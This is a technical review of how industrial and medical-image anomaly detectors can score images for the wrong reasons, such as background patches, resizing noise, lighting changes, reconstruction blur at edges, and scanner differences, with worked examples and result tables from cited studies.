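For macaroni, the share of pairs in which a good image outscored a defective one fell from 4.6% to 0.9%, so background patches caused about four fifths of the detector's ranking errors on that product. The background may still have distorted the scores for cable, even though the change there was tiny. If it had raised the scores of defective images, it would have improved the ranking and increased AUROC.

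Wang also checked where the eight highest-scoring patches fell on normal training images. For nine of the 12 products in VisA, an inspection dataset, an average of at least 40% of these patches lay outside the object. This was true for only two of the 30 products in Real-IAD, a larger dataset. Wang warns that incomplete masks can produce such figures. The background also often fills more than 40% of a picture, and in that case the share of randomly chosen patches outside the object would also reach 40% on average.

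A mask can also remove background noise from the anomaly map without changing the anomaly score. Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau (2026), in *RADIOlogy*, describe a detector that needs no normal examples. It compares image features with phrases such as "flawless" and "with defect". This comparison produces noise on plain backgrounds because they have so little content, so the method gives background patches the lowest value in the map. But the image's anomaly score comes from a separate summary of the whole picture, which the mask doesn't affect, so a clean map from this detector doesn't show that the background had no influence on the score.

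### Alarms in the wrong place

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) examines how often an alarm on a defective image comes from the defect. The main test used 120 images with tiny defects from ISP-AD, a collection of real production faults recorded with three optical methods. Deng set each detector's threshold so that at most about 10% of normal images should exceed it, and noted which patches determined the score.

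On images from the method called ASM, PatchCore raised alarms in 43 of 123 trials on defective images (35%), over three different splits of the normal images. The highest-scoring patch touched the defect in only three of those 43, even after Deng widened the mask by one patch. PatchCore raised alarms on only 6.8% of the normal images, so something distinguished the two groups, but it was mostly not at the annotated spot. These alarms were correct but apparently had the wrong cause. There may be another explanation, such as a real fault that the annotators left out, and the 123 trials involve only 41 different images.

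A detector with DINOv2 features did better on the same images, with 47 of its 87 alarms on the defect. On images from LSM-2, another of the three methods, 68 of its 70 alarms were on the defect. Deng then compared each image's alarm location with the masks of *other* defective images. An alarm touched the mask in 68.7% of trials with the correct masks and in 68.0% with masks from other images. The defects evidently lie in nearly the same place every time, so a detector that always marked that place would look just as accurate. The overlap therefore doesn't show whether this detector responded to the defects.

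The right masks were clearly better than the borrowed ones in only one of the nine combinations of three detectors and three optical methods. The results were more reassuring on a second dataset, of magnetic tiles. Two PatchCore-like detectors raised an alarm at the right spot on 26% and 30% of the defective images, compared with 6% and 7% when scored against borrowed masks. Still, about 30% of the first detector's correct alarms and about 20% of the second's came from somewhere other than the defect.

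Masks borrowed from other images would also fix one weakness of the Clever Hans score. An analyst can take the heatmap's similarity to its own image's mask and subtract its average similarity to the other images' masks. A blank heatmap then averages exactly zero over a whole test set, whatever the size of the defects.

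## Detectors that respond to pixel noise and image resizing

Before a detector scores a photograph, software usually shrinks it to a standard size. In 2024, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a detector on images shrunk with a crude method, then tested it on images shrunk with a better one. The share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved. The detector's heatmaps had not looked badly wrong, because most of the score came from the defects.

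The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 under the title *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

### Dividing a score among frequencies

The D2Neighbors detector scores an image by taking a soft minimum of its squared distances to all the training images. This score is the KDE's score divided by γ, so the two detectors rank images identically if they use the same γ. Kauffmann and colleagues chose γ so that, on average, the equivalent of a quarter of the training images contributed to the score, which is about 62 images for wood.

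LRP divides this score among the pixels as it does for the KDE. To divide it among frequencies as well, the researchers added a virtual layer that applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the image and immediately reverses it. The DCT describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, and the highest frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. The detector receives the same pixels as before, so its score doesn't change, but the backward pass can now assign relevance to the frequencies.

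The DCT preserves squared distances. If Δⱼ is the difference between the image and training image j, and vₖ is wave k, then

‖Δⱼ‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · Δⱼ)².

Each frequency therefore receives its share of the squared difference. With Rⱼ as the part of the score that LRP assigns to training image j, frequency k collects

Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ (vₖ · Δⱼ)² / ‖Δⱼ‖².

The same calculation can divide the score among pixels and frequencies jointly. Take just two pixels, which differ from the training image by 0.5 and 0.3. The DCT splits these differences into a common part of 0.4 for both pixels and a contrast of +0.1 for one and −0.1 for the other. Multiplying each pixel's difference by each of its two parts gives the following contributions:

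| | Common part (low frequency) | Contrast (high frequency) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Second pixel | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The right-hand column is the ordinary pixel heatmap, and the bottom row is the frequency explanation. Individual entries can be negative, but the totals can't.

When Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to D2Neighbors, they found that a "non-negligible" part of the score came from irrelevant background pixels and was mostly high-frequency. The defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the heatmaps marked the border of a bottle, the printing on a capsule, specks on a pill, the stripes in wood and the bristles of a toothbrush.

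Random pixel noise is also mostly high-frequency, because it spreads about evenly over all the waves and few of them are low-frequency. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 waves per colour channel. The 189 with the lowest frequencies, which describe the large shapes, contain about 0.4% of the noise.

### Switching to a better resizing method

The frequency explanation can be tested by removing high frequencies. If they contribute to the score, removing them should lower it, and the detector should start to miss defective images whose scores were close to the threshold.

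Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels across to 224 leaves one pixel for about every 21 in the original. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of those 21 pixels with all its noise, while antialiased resizing averages neighbouring pixels. If the noise in the 21 pixels is independent, a plain average divides the noise's contribution to a squared distance by 21.

Kauffmann and colleagues trained D2Neighbors on images resized with the nearest-neighbour method, then tested it on images resized with that method and with a second one. They also tested PatchCore and versions of D2Neighbors that sum the absolute values (ℓ1) or fourth powers (ℓ4) of differences instead of their squares (ℓ2). The table gives F1 scores before and after the change in resizing method.

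| Detector | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
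| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.85 |

The ℓ2 version's missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Its performance dropped most on wood, where fine texture covers the whole picture. The ℓ1 version did worst on capsules, which lie on a slightly rough surface that adds noise everywhere.

The researchers could have expected trouble from resizing, since aliasing had already affected their one-class SVM in 2018.

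### Why the choice of distance matters

This invented example compares how much noise and a defect contribute to each of the three distances. Noise makes each of the 150,528 values in a colour image differ from the nearest normal image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a defect makes 300 values differ by 0.5. The table lists the sums after each difference is raised to the power 1, 2 or 4.

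| Distance | Noise | Defect | Noise as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | about 2,400 | 150 | 94% |
| ℓ2 | 60 | 75 | 45% |
| ℓ4 | 0.07 | 19 | 0.4% |

Under ℓ2, a good image scores about 60 and the defective one about 135, so a threshold of 100 separates them. If better resizing removes all the noise, the defective image scores 75 and passes. Under ℓ4, removing the noise makes almost no difference.

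The ℓ1 detector can work well before the switch, even though 94% of its score is noise. Random differences largely cancel out in such a large sum, so the total noise varies by only about 5 from one image to the next, much less than the 150 that the defect adds. The noise therefore adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the threshold already includes that amount. The detector fails when the amount changes but the threshold stays the same.

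In this example, artifacts drive the scores, but the order of the images depends on the defect. The defective image still scores higher than the good one after the switch, so the AUROC doesn't change, and lowering the threshold would restore the detector. The same effect may partly explain the results of Kauffmann and colleagues, who attribute the extra misses to a fall in all the anomaly scores and report F1 scores but no AUROC for this test. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that the scores depended on high frequencies, but weaker evidence that high frequencies helped the detector tell good parts from bad ones.

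The ℓ4 version's average F1 fell by eight points, although the example also predicts almost no drop. Besides faint noise, real high-frequency content includes details such as specks and bristles. These can differ strongly from the training images at a few pixels, and fourth powers give such pixels even more weight.

Antialiasing may also weaken the defects themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest this happened with PatchCore on toothbrushes, where the defect can be a few thin, bent bristles. Most of PatchCore's average loss comes from toothbrushes, and it lost only one to four points on the other categories, so its result is poor evidence that it relied on background noise. The bent bristles are still detectable in smoother images, since PatchCore did very well on toothbrushes when the researchers blurred all the images before both training and testing.

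An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by resizing the image with antialiasing only outside the defect mask. Since the defect stays the same, any fall in the score must come from the background, at least for a detector that compares raw pixels.

### How far the resizing result reaches

The researchers kept only the five MVTec AD categories on which the ℓ2 version had an F1 score above 0.9. This selection suits a search for detectors that perform well for the wrong reason, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in the other ten categories.

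An F1 score above 0.9 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the wood test set has 60 defective images and only 19 good ones. A detector that rejected every image would score 0.86. D2Neighbors scored 0.93. If it missed 4% of the wood defects, its average miss rate over the five categories, it must also have rejected about six of the 19 good panels. After the switch, it scored 0.67, far below the 0.86 for rejecting every image.

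The main model is much simpler than current detectors, and the experiment tests only one change, in one direction. A detector trained on smooth images and used on noisy ones would presumably fail in the opposite way, by rejecting good parts. PatchCore's published scores on MVTec AD are higher than those in this study even before the switch, and Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the resizing method.

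JPEG compression should have related effects. It applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the high frequencies most coarsely. This removes fine noise, much as antialiasing does, but it can also add visible edges between the blocks. A detector like D2Neighbors could therefore give a compressed image a lower or a higher score. The main recent robustness tests of industrial detectors vary lighting, camera position, blur and noise, but not compression.

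### Simulated and real changes on the production line

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors under such changes. On three industrial datasets, they altered every test image with one or two random effects: blur or noise, different colours or shadows, and a slight rotation, crop or change of perspective. They also used AeBAD, a set of aircraft engine blade photographs with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle. The table shows image AUROC in per cent for four of the detectors. RD4AD trains one network to reproduce another's features, MMR fills in hidden parts of the image, and GLASS learns from artificial defects.

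| Detector | Three datasets, original | With simulated changes | Engine blades, same conditions | With real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |

AUROC understates how much the image changes would harm factory inspection. With the threshold set to miss 2% of defective parts, PatchCore passed 41% of the good parts on the original images but only 14% on the altered ones. RD4AD fell from 45% to 2%.

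These losses don't show that the detectors relied on artifacts, because a detector that responded only to defects would lose accuracy too. According to the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, the blur could be strong enough to soften fine detail, and the crop could remove up to a fifth of the picture, possibly including the defect. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore was the most robust because it doesn't use the first layer of its pretrained network, but they didn't test this by changing the layers.

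The simulated changes also hurt three of the four detectors in the table much more than the real changes did, so the size of a simulated loss is a poor predictor of the loss on a production line.

### Separating lost ability from shifted scores

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) chose image changes that leave every part visible. They darkened images by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank the scene by 5%, 10% or 15% and filled in the margin. They didn't brighten images, because that can turn light areas plain white and erase parts. The test images came from MVTec LOCO, where the anomalies are mostly missing, extra or wrongly combined parts.

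Each image randomly received one of the six changes or none. CSAD's AUROC fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD's from 96.4% to 62.3%, although these two detectors were the best on unaltered images. To find out why, Efe and Temizel calculated the AUROC for each condition separately. A detector that does badly within a single condition, such as when all the images are equally dark, has lost some of its ability to tell good images from bad ones. If it does well within each condition but badly on the mixture, its scores have shifted between conditions, so a dark good image can score higher than a bright bad one.

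| Detector | Total loss (points) | Loss within a condition | Loss from mixing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 29.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 34.1 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 15.3 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 9.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

A factory could recover most of the performance SALAD lost by setting a separate threshold for each lighting condition, but this would help CSAD much less. The same calculation would show how much of D2Neighbors' drop in performance after the resizing switch came from a shift in scores.

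Efe and Temizel also found that, at the strongest settings, both CSAD and SALAD scored most good images above the median anomaly in the unaltered set. This is more direct evidence than a fall in AUROC, because the products are faultless and only the brightness or size of the images changed. The altered images still contained the information needed to find the anomalies, since the researchers' own classifier, trained on edited pictures of faulty products without any darkening or shrinking, lost only 0.7 points.

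A high score for a dark good image shows which false alarms to expect when the lighting varies, but it doesn't mean that the detector used brightness to find anomalies in the original test set, where the lighting hardly varied. The lighting changes were also simulated, and real low light adds sensor noise and uneven illumination.

### Real lighting changes in MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025; published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026) introduced a successor to MVTec AD with eight new inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. One hidden test set uses regular lighting, and another, according to MVTec, shows the same scenes under varied lighting. Any difference between a detector's results on the two sets therefore comes from the lighting, not from different products or defects.

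*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists pixel-level F1 scores for several detectors on both sets. MSFlow fell from 21.8% to 9.0% and EfficientAD from 15.4% to 8.0%. RD, which Baitieva and colleagues call RD4AD, fell only from 18.1% to 16.7%, although simulated changes had reduced its performance to chance in their test. PatchCore fell from 3.7% to 3.4%, but its initial score was too low to fall much further.

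SuperAD compares DINOv2 features with those of 16 normal images per product. Under varied lighting, its pixel-level F1 fell by four to five points, while its F1 for whole images rose from 70.2% to 74.4%. The unfamiliar light may have raised scores in general, so more defective images crossed the threshold even though the detector located the defects less well. Zhang and colleagues also show false alarms on bright reflections and air bubbles. These are direct examples of a score responding to irrelevant content, but they don't show how often this happens.

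Lighting changes can raise or lower a detector's performance. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports separate results for each lighting condition, using two versions of a recent detector. Underexposure lowered the image AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 points, while overexposure raised it by 0.7 and 1.1. These figures compare only images taken in the same light, so they exclude any shift in scores between conditions. Such shifts accounted for most of SALAD's loss on MVTec LOCO.

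Researchers could measure that shift with the public test images of MVTec AD 2, which show the same scenes under different lighting. Subtracting a good part's score under regular light from its score in dim light gives the effect of lighting alone. If that effect is as large as the usual gap between good and defective parts, dim light can trigger as many alarms as a real defect.

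## Reconstruction errors that follow edges, texture and brightness

Reconstruction error works as an anomaly score only if the model redraws normal content accurately and fails to redraw anomalies. But models make some of their largest errors at edges and in fine texture, as with the bottle whose heatmap marked the outside instead of the contamination.

### What a residual is made of

Let h be the image as it would look without the anomaly, and let a be the anomaly's contrast, the brightness it adds or removes at each pixel. The camera or scanner records x = h + a. The model outputs r(x) = h + e, where e is its own error. The residual x − r(x) is therefore

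- a − e inside the anomalous region;
- −e everywhere else.

Suppose a lesion is 0.05 brighter than healthy tissue on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model replaces it perfectly with healthy tissue. The residual on the lesion is 0.05. If the model blurs the edges of normal structures and errs by 0.15 there, the residual on the edges is three times as large, or nine times after squaring. Any threshold low enough to flag the lesion also flags the edges. With 300 lesion pixels and 2,000 edge pixels, the Dice score can't exceed 0.23, even though the model replaced the lesion perfectly.

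Training an autoencoder on squared error tends to produce blur, because the narrow middle layer can't store the exact position of every edge. Suppose the brightness jumps by 0.3 at an edge, and a pixel is equally likely to lie on either side. Predicting the brightness of one side is wrong by 0.3 half the time, so the average squared error is 0.045. Predicting the midpoint is always wrong by 0.15, but the average squared error is only 0.0225. Training therefore favours the midpoint, which looks like blur. Fine texture blurs too, because it contains many such edges.

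Sharper reconstructions don't necessarily reduce these errors, because a sharp edge in the wrong place also leaves a residual. In *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020) found that a model with adversarial training produced the sharpest brain images but often changed the patient's anatomy.

An error in overall brightness can make a lesion look more normal than the healthy tissue around it. If the reconstruction is 0.03 too bright everywhere, perhaps because the scan came from an unfamiliar scanner, healthy tissue has a residual of 0.03. A lesion 0.05 brighter than healthy tissue has a residual of only 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, while one 0.05 darker has a residual of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

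### The blind spot around average brightness

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, tested how much these errors matter on MRI scans of 800 healthy young adults. They kept 40% of the scans for testing and used the central slice of each. In every test slice they altered a disc with a radius of 20 pixels at a random place in the brain, so they knew what the healthy version looked like. They measured average precision, the share of marked pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds.

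In the first experiment, the researchers filled the disc with a single shade of grey and imitated an imperfect autoencoder by blurring the healthy slice. This model always removes the anomaly, so only its errors on normal content can worsen detection. Even slight blurring sharply reduced average precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. Brain pixels averaged 0.446, so these discs differed little from the tissue they replaced. Very bright discs remained easier to find, partly because few brain pixels were brighter than 0.6. When they spread the brain's brightness values evenly over the whole scale, performance fell across that scale too.

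The second experiment changed the texture but barely changed the average brightness. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc gave almost the same results as filling it with plain grey at 0.44. A person would notice the scrambled patch immediately, but a residual compares each pixel only with its own reconstruction, so the arrangement of the pixels makes no difference. Discs were even harder to detect when the researchers pulled the tissue towards the centre or pushed it outwards.

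Meissen and colleagues then replaced the blur with trained models. The models produced similar curves when they reconstructed healthy slices, with a marked drop around a brightness of 0.4. The VQ-VAE, an elaborate autoencoder, performed like a blur of 0.61 pixels, and the plain autoencoders performed like a blur of 5 pixels. Plain autoencoders with larger middle layers did slightly better than those with smaller ones. When the models reconstructed the altered slices instead, the plain autoencoders with larger middle layers did worse, and the VQ-VAE's performance fell the most because it also reproduced the discs. Models with lower reconstruction error tended to locate anomalies less accurately.

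Artificial discs don't represent all diseases, and some anomalies, such as an enlarged structure, aren't changes in brightness or texture. But the results help explain why residuals had worked best on scans where lesions are bright. In four public collections of such scans, Meissen and colleagues found that lesion pixels tended to be brighter than normal ones, which also makes a plain brightness threshold a serious competitor. They suspected that the problem is less severe in colour photographs of industrial products, but didn't test this.

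### Why researchers trim the edge of the brain

Software usually removes the skull from a brain scan and sets everything outside the brain to black. This creates a sharp edge in brightness around the entire brain. If tissue with a brightness of 0.45 meets black, a blurred reconstruction can be wrong by more than 0.2 on both sides of the edge, far more than the contrast of a faint lesion.

Baur and colleagues therefore multiplied each residual by a slightly shrunken brain mask. This removes the errors at the brain's boundary and some of those in its surface folds, which differ greatly between people. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Behrendt, Maack and colleagues, 2023) and *FDP* (2025) both eroded the mask three times.

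The trimming also deletes real tissue, so a lesion confined to the brain's outer surface disappears along with the false alarms. One round of erosion typically removes a layer one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) thick. Behrendt and colleagues used 2 mm voxels, so three rounds remove about 6 mm, while the cortex is only about 2 to 4 mm thick.

They also replaced each voxel's residual with the median of the 5 by 5 by 5 block around it. A lesion of 62 voxels or fewer fills less than half of such a block, so the median can't exceed the largest residual in the healthy tissue around it. Lesions smaller than about half a cubic centimetre therefore can't produce a clear signal. Because a clean map after these steps is weak evidence about the model, the raw residual is a better starting point for an analyst who wants to know what drove the score.

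### When the model copies the anomaly

The opposite failure, which researchers call the identity shortcut, occurs when e = a. The model reproduces the anomaly exactly, so a − e is zero and the anomaly cannot be detected.

Baur and colleagues compared two autoencoders. One stored each slice in 128 numbers, and the other kept an 8 by 8 grid with 128 numbers per cell. On scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, the grid model's reconstruction error was 27% lower on normal pixels but 56% lower on lesions, and the best possible Dice score fell from 0.39 to 0.23. On brain tumours the two models did about equally well, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't always make detection worse.

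Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *BoRAD*, describe the shortcut in terms of information. Let Z be the model's internal code for the input X. The model acts almost as an identity function when

I(X; Z) ≈ H(X),

which means that the code carries nearly all the information in the input. Training on normal images never penalises such copying. A single network layer can learn to copy by multiplying its input by 1 and adding 0. Hoang and colleagues argue that the temptation grows when one model has to cover many products, because learning what each product normally looks like becomes harder while copying stays easy.

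Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutBreaker*, found signs of this in a model trained on all 30 products of Real-IAD to reconstruct the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. Without a bottleneck, the training loss was almost zero, and the average anomaly scores were 0.024 for normal images and 0.029 for defective ones. The AUROC was still 84.7%, since even a small gap can rank most defective images above normal ones. A narrow, noisy bottleneck raised the AUROC to 88.7%.

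Tang and colleagues also prove that a code with fewer dimensions than its input can't reproduce every possible input. It could still reproduce the defects that actually occur. BoRAD's training discourages copying, but the researchers' measure of copying on MVTec AD fell only from 0.914, in the variant that copied most, to 0.887. Average precision for pixels rose from 50.6% to 54.3%.

In the identity shortcut, the model copies the defect into its reconstruction, which removes the defect's contribution to the anomaly score. Despite the name "shortcut", this differs from relying on an artifact such as a watermark, which raises the score for an irrelevant reason. Both problems can occur in the same image, because once the defect's residual is gone, any remaining score comes from edges and texture. A heatmap of that score would show the edges but not that the model had copied the defect, so the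 analyst has to look at the reconstruction itself.

### Likelihood scores and simple images

Some generative models estimate the probability p(x) of an image. Using −log p(x) as an anomaly score can fail badly, even though anomalies are by definition improbable. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

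Serrà and colleagues traced much of the effect to image complexity in 2020. The quantity −log₂ p(x) is the number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image. Smooth images need few bits under almost any model, so they look probable even when they show the wrong thing. Serrà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting L(x), the image's size under a general compression format such as PNG:

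S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

In an invented example, a normal wood panel needs 4.0 bits per pixel under the model and 4.5 as a PNG file, while a smooth plastic sheet needs 2.5 and 2.0. The likelihood alone rates the plastic as more normal. Subtracting the PNG figure from the model's gives corrected scores of −0.5 for the wood and 0.5 for the plastic, which correctly rank the plastic as more anomalous.

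Reconstruction error also depends on how hard an image is to reconstruct. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) point out in *ARES* that squared error is a negative log-likelihood assuming that errors have the same spread for every image. This assumption doesn't fit richly textured normal images, which are harder to reconstruct than plain ones and so get higher scores.

Later tests give little reason to return to raw likelihoods. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) used a variational autoencoder, which estimates a lower bound on the likelihood from the reconstruction error and a measure of how unusual the internal code is. Used alone, the code term rated handwritten digits and pure noise as more normal than brain scans, with an AUROC of 0.00. The reconstruction error was large enough to correct this in the full bound. But for finding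 slices with tumours, the full bound had an AUROC of 0.73, only slightly higher than the 0.72 for reconstruction error alone.

Goodge and colleagues also tried using the likelihoods of compressed codes, instead of images, as one part of their score. With nine digit classes as normal and one as anomalous, the AUROC was 86.3%, compared with 93.3% when they used the Local Outlier Factor for that part. Brain imaging researchers now mostly avoid the problem. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) sort recent methods into two main groups, those that score reconstruction errors and those that score differences between features.

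### What diffusion models change

A diffusion model adds noise to a scan and then removes it, which makes exact copying harder but still allows sharp detail. The noise also erases some of the scan's local brightness, so parts of the reconstruction can be too light or too dark. Behrendt and colleagues added a second network that summarises the original scan in 128 numbers to guide the denoising. They intended this summary to carry the coarse brightness but too little detail to copy a lesion.

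The table compares their model with others. The error on healthy scans is an average per pixel. The Dice scores use the threshold that worked best on each test set, so they overstate performance.

| Model | Error on healthy scans | Dice, tumours | Dice, stroke | Dice, multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.032 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.008 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
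| Diffusion model | 0.014 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Diffusion model with summary | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Feature autoencoder | not applicable | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| RD4AD (features) | not applicable | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Better reconstruction clearly went along with better tumour detection, which qualifies the result of Meissen and colleagues. The denoising autoencoder was an exception, and its results support theirs. It reconstructed healthy scans most accurately but did worse than the plain autoencoder on multiple sclerosis. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of eight years of research, describes the same trade-off and adds that measures against copying can alter healthy tissue in the reconstruction.

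Even the best model's errors could cause many false alarms. On the tumour scans, its average error was 7.4 times as large on diseased tissue as on healthy tissue. But healthy pixels far outnumber diseased ones, and the average doesn't show the high errors in the minority of healthy pixels that lie at edges.

Frotscher and colleagues found similar limits in a much larger test, with about 3,000 healthy training scans for each of two MRI settings. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 across methods and diseases, and all six methods did worse when there was less diseased tissue. Adding more healthy training scans improved results only modestly. The researchers conclude that the methods are the main limit, which fits the view that a residual's faults come largely from how it measures difference.

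### Comparing features and patterns instead of pixels

Reconstruction errors measured on network features can reflect texture and shape, which pixel residuals miss. Frotscher and colleagues found that feature-based methods were more robust on scans from unfamiliar scanners but detected small lesions poorly. A feature usually summarises a neighbourhood of pixels, so a lesion of a few pixels may hardly change it. The table shows the same weakness on multiple sclerosis, where both feature-based methods did worse than the plain autoencoder.

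*AREPAS* (2025) combines both kinds of comparison by multiplying the pixel residual by a map from a second network that compares patches. If the map's value is 0.9 at the lesion and 0.1 at a blurred edge, the earlier residuals of 0.05 and 0.15 become 0.045 and 0.015, so the lesion now scores higher than the edge. A lesion with no pixel residual still scores zero.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the pattern inside two small patches p and q. When their average brightness is equal, it reduces to

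SSIM = (2 cov(p, q) + c) / (var(p) + var(q) + c),

where c is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for brightness values from 0 to 1. Take a patch whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.05. Shuffling them leaves the variance unchanged but brings the covariance close to zero, so the SSIM with the original falls from 1 to about 0.15. In principle this fills the gap that Meissen and colleagues found.

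But blur also destroys the pattern. If the model reconstructs healthy texture as a flat patch with the right average, the SSIM is about 0.26, nearly as low as for the scrambled patch. SSIM is therefore a promising anomaly score only for models that reproduce texture well. Behrendt and colleagues used it to grade reconstructions of healthy scans, where the plain autoencoder averaged 0.76 and their diffusion model 0.97. Those figures suggest that diffusion models are better suited to an SSIM-based score, but they don't measure how well the score finds lesions.

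### Adjusting the score for the expected error

An error of 0.15 is unremarkable at an edge where the model always errs by that much. Locally adapted scores account for this by comparing each error with what is usual for similar content. Goodge and colleagues subtract the median error of the ten training images whose internal codes are closest:

score = ‖x − r(x)‖² − median of ‖xⱼ − r(xⱼ)‖² over the neighbours xⱼ.

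They then add half of a second score that measures how isolated the code is. The adjustment is useful because some digits are easier to redraw than others. For an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a one but low for a two. When nine digits were treated as normal, the adapted score reached an AUROC of 93%, compared with 80% and 84% for two autoencoders with standard scores. On small pictures of clothing, the gain was only about one point. The method depends heavily on clean training data. When unnoticed anomalies made up 1% of the training set, its AUROC on digits fell to 52%.

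This correction applies to whole images, so it can't make a lesion stand out from an edge in the same scan. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) adjusts each pixel separately. It measures differences with LPIPS, which compares images using a network's features. It then converts each difference to a Z-score by subtracting the usual difference at that pixel in normal slices and dividing by its usual spread. If the usual difference at an edge is 0.15, a new difference of 0.15 there gives a Z-score of zero. This works only if the same structure appears at the same pixel in every scan, which is rarely true of the brain's folds.

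Hadzic, Urschler and Bercea (2026), in *VariaFlow*, estimate the expected variation from the scan itself. Their model hides part of the scan, fills it in from the surroundings, and repeats this with different random noise. The score at each pixel is

S = R / (σ + γ),

where R is the difference from the median reconstruction, σ is the standard deviation of the reconstructions, and γ = 0.025 prevents division by tiny numbers. Suppose the filled-in versions vary by 0.10 at an edge and by 0.01 on the lesion. The edge scores 0.15/0.125 = 1.2 and the lesion 0.05/0.035 = 1.4, so the lesion now ranks higher.

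The correction works only if the reconstructions differ at the edge. If the model blurs the edge the same way every time, σ might also be 0.01 there, and the edge would score 4.3. Hadzic and colleagues argue that good generative models replace lesions consistently and vary most where healthy anatomy varies, whereas some earlier methods assumed the most variation on anomalies. Simply averaging many reconstructions doesn't have the same effect, and Baur and colleagues had earlier found that it made little difference.

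On two tumour collections from outside the training data, VariaFlow reached an average precision of 0.42, compared with 0.31 and 0.28 for the best earlier method tested. On stroke scans from a collection that had also supplied healthy training slices, it scored 0.53, below the earlier method's 0.58. For lesions of fewer than 71 pixels, its Dice scores were 0.19 for stroke and only 0.02 and 0.03 for tumours. These scores may understate how well the map marks small lesions, because the researchers chose one threshold per collection and large lesions dominated both tumour sets. Frotscher and colleagues also found that the choice of threshold mattered most for small lesions.

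## Scanner differences and simple baselines in medical anomaly detection

To test a medical anomaly detector, researchers need scans of healthy people and of patients. If the two groups come from different hospitals, their scans also differ in scanner and preprocessing, and the people often differ in age. Each of these differences can raise the anomaly score. Suppose healthy people score 10 on average on the scanner used for the training data and 14 on another scanner, and a tumour adds 1. Patients from the second hospital then score 5 points higher on average than healthy people from the first, but only 1 of those points comes from the tumour. The AUROC could be nearly perfect even if the detector can hardly tell patients from healthy people within either hospital.

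### How common test sets mix disease with source

Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* that many public collections of patient scans contain no healthy people, so most studies get their healthy scans from elsewhere. A typical study takes healthy volunteers from IXI, a London collection, or CamCAN, a Cambridge one, and patients from BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans from many institutions. The BraTS organisers had already removed the skulls from the images and resampled them, so even the preprocessing can differ between the two groups.

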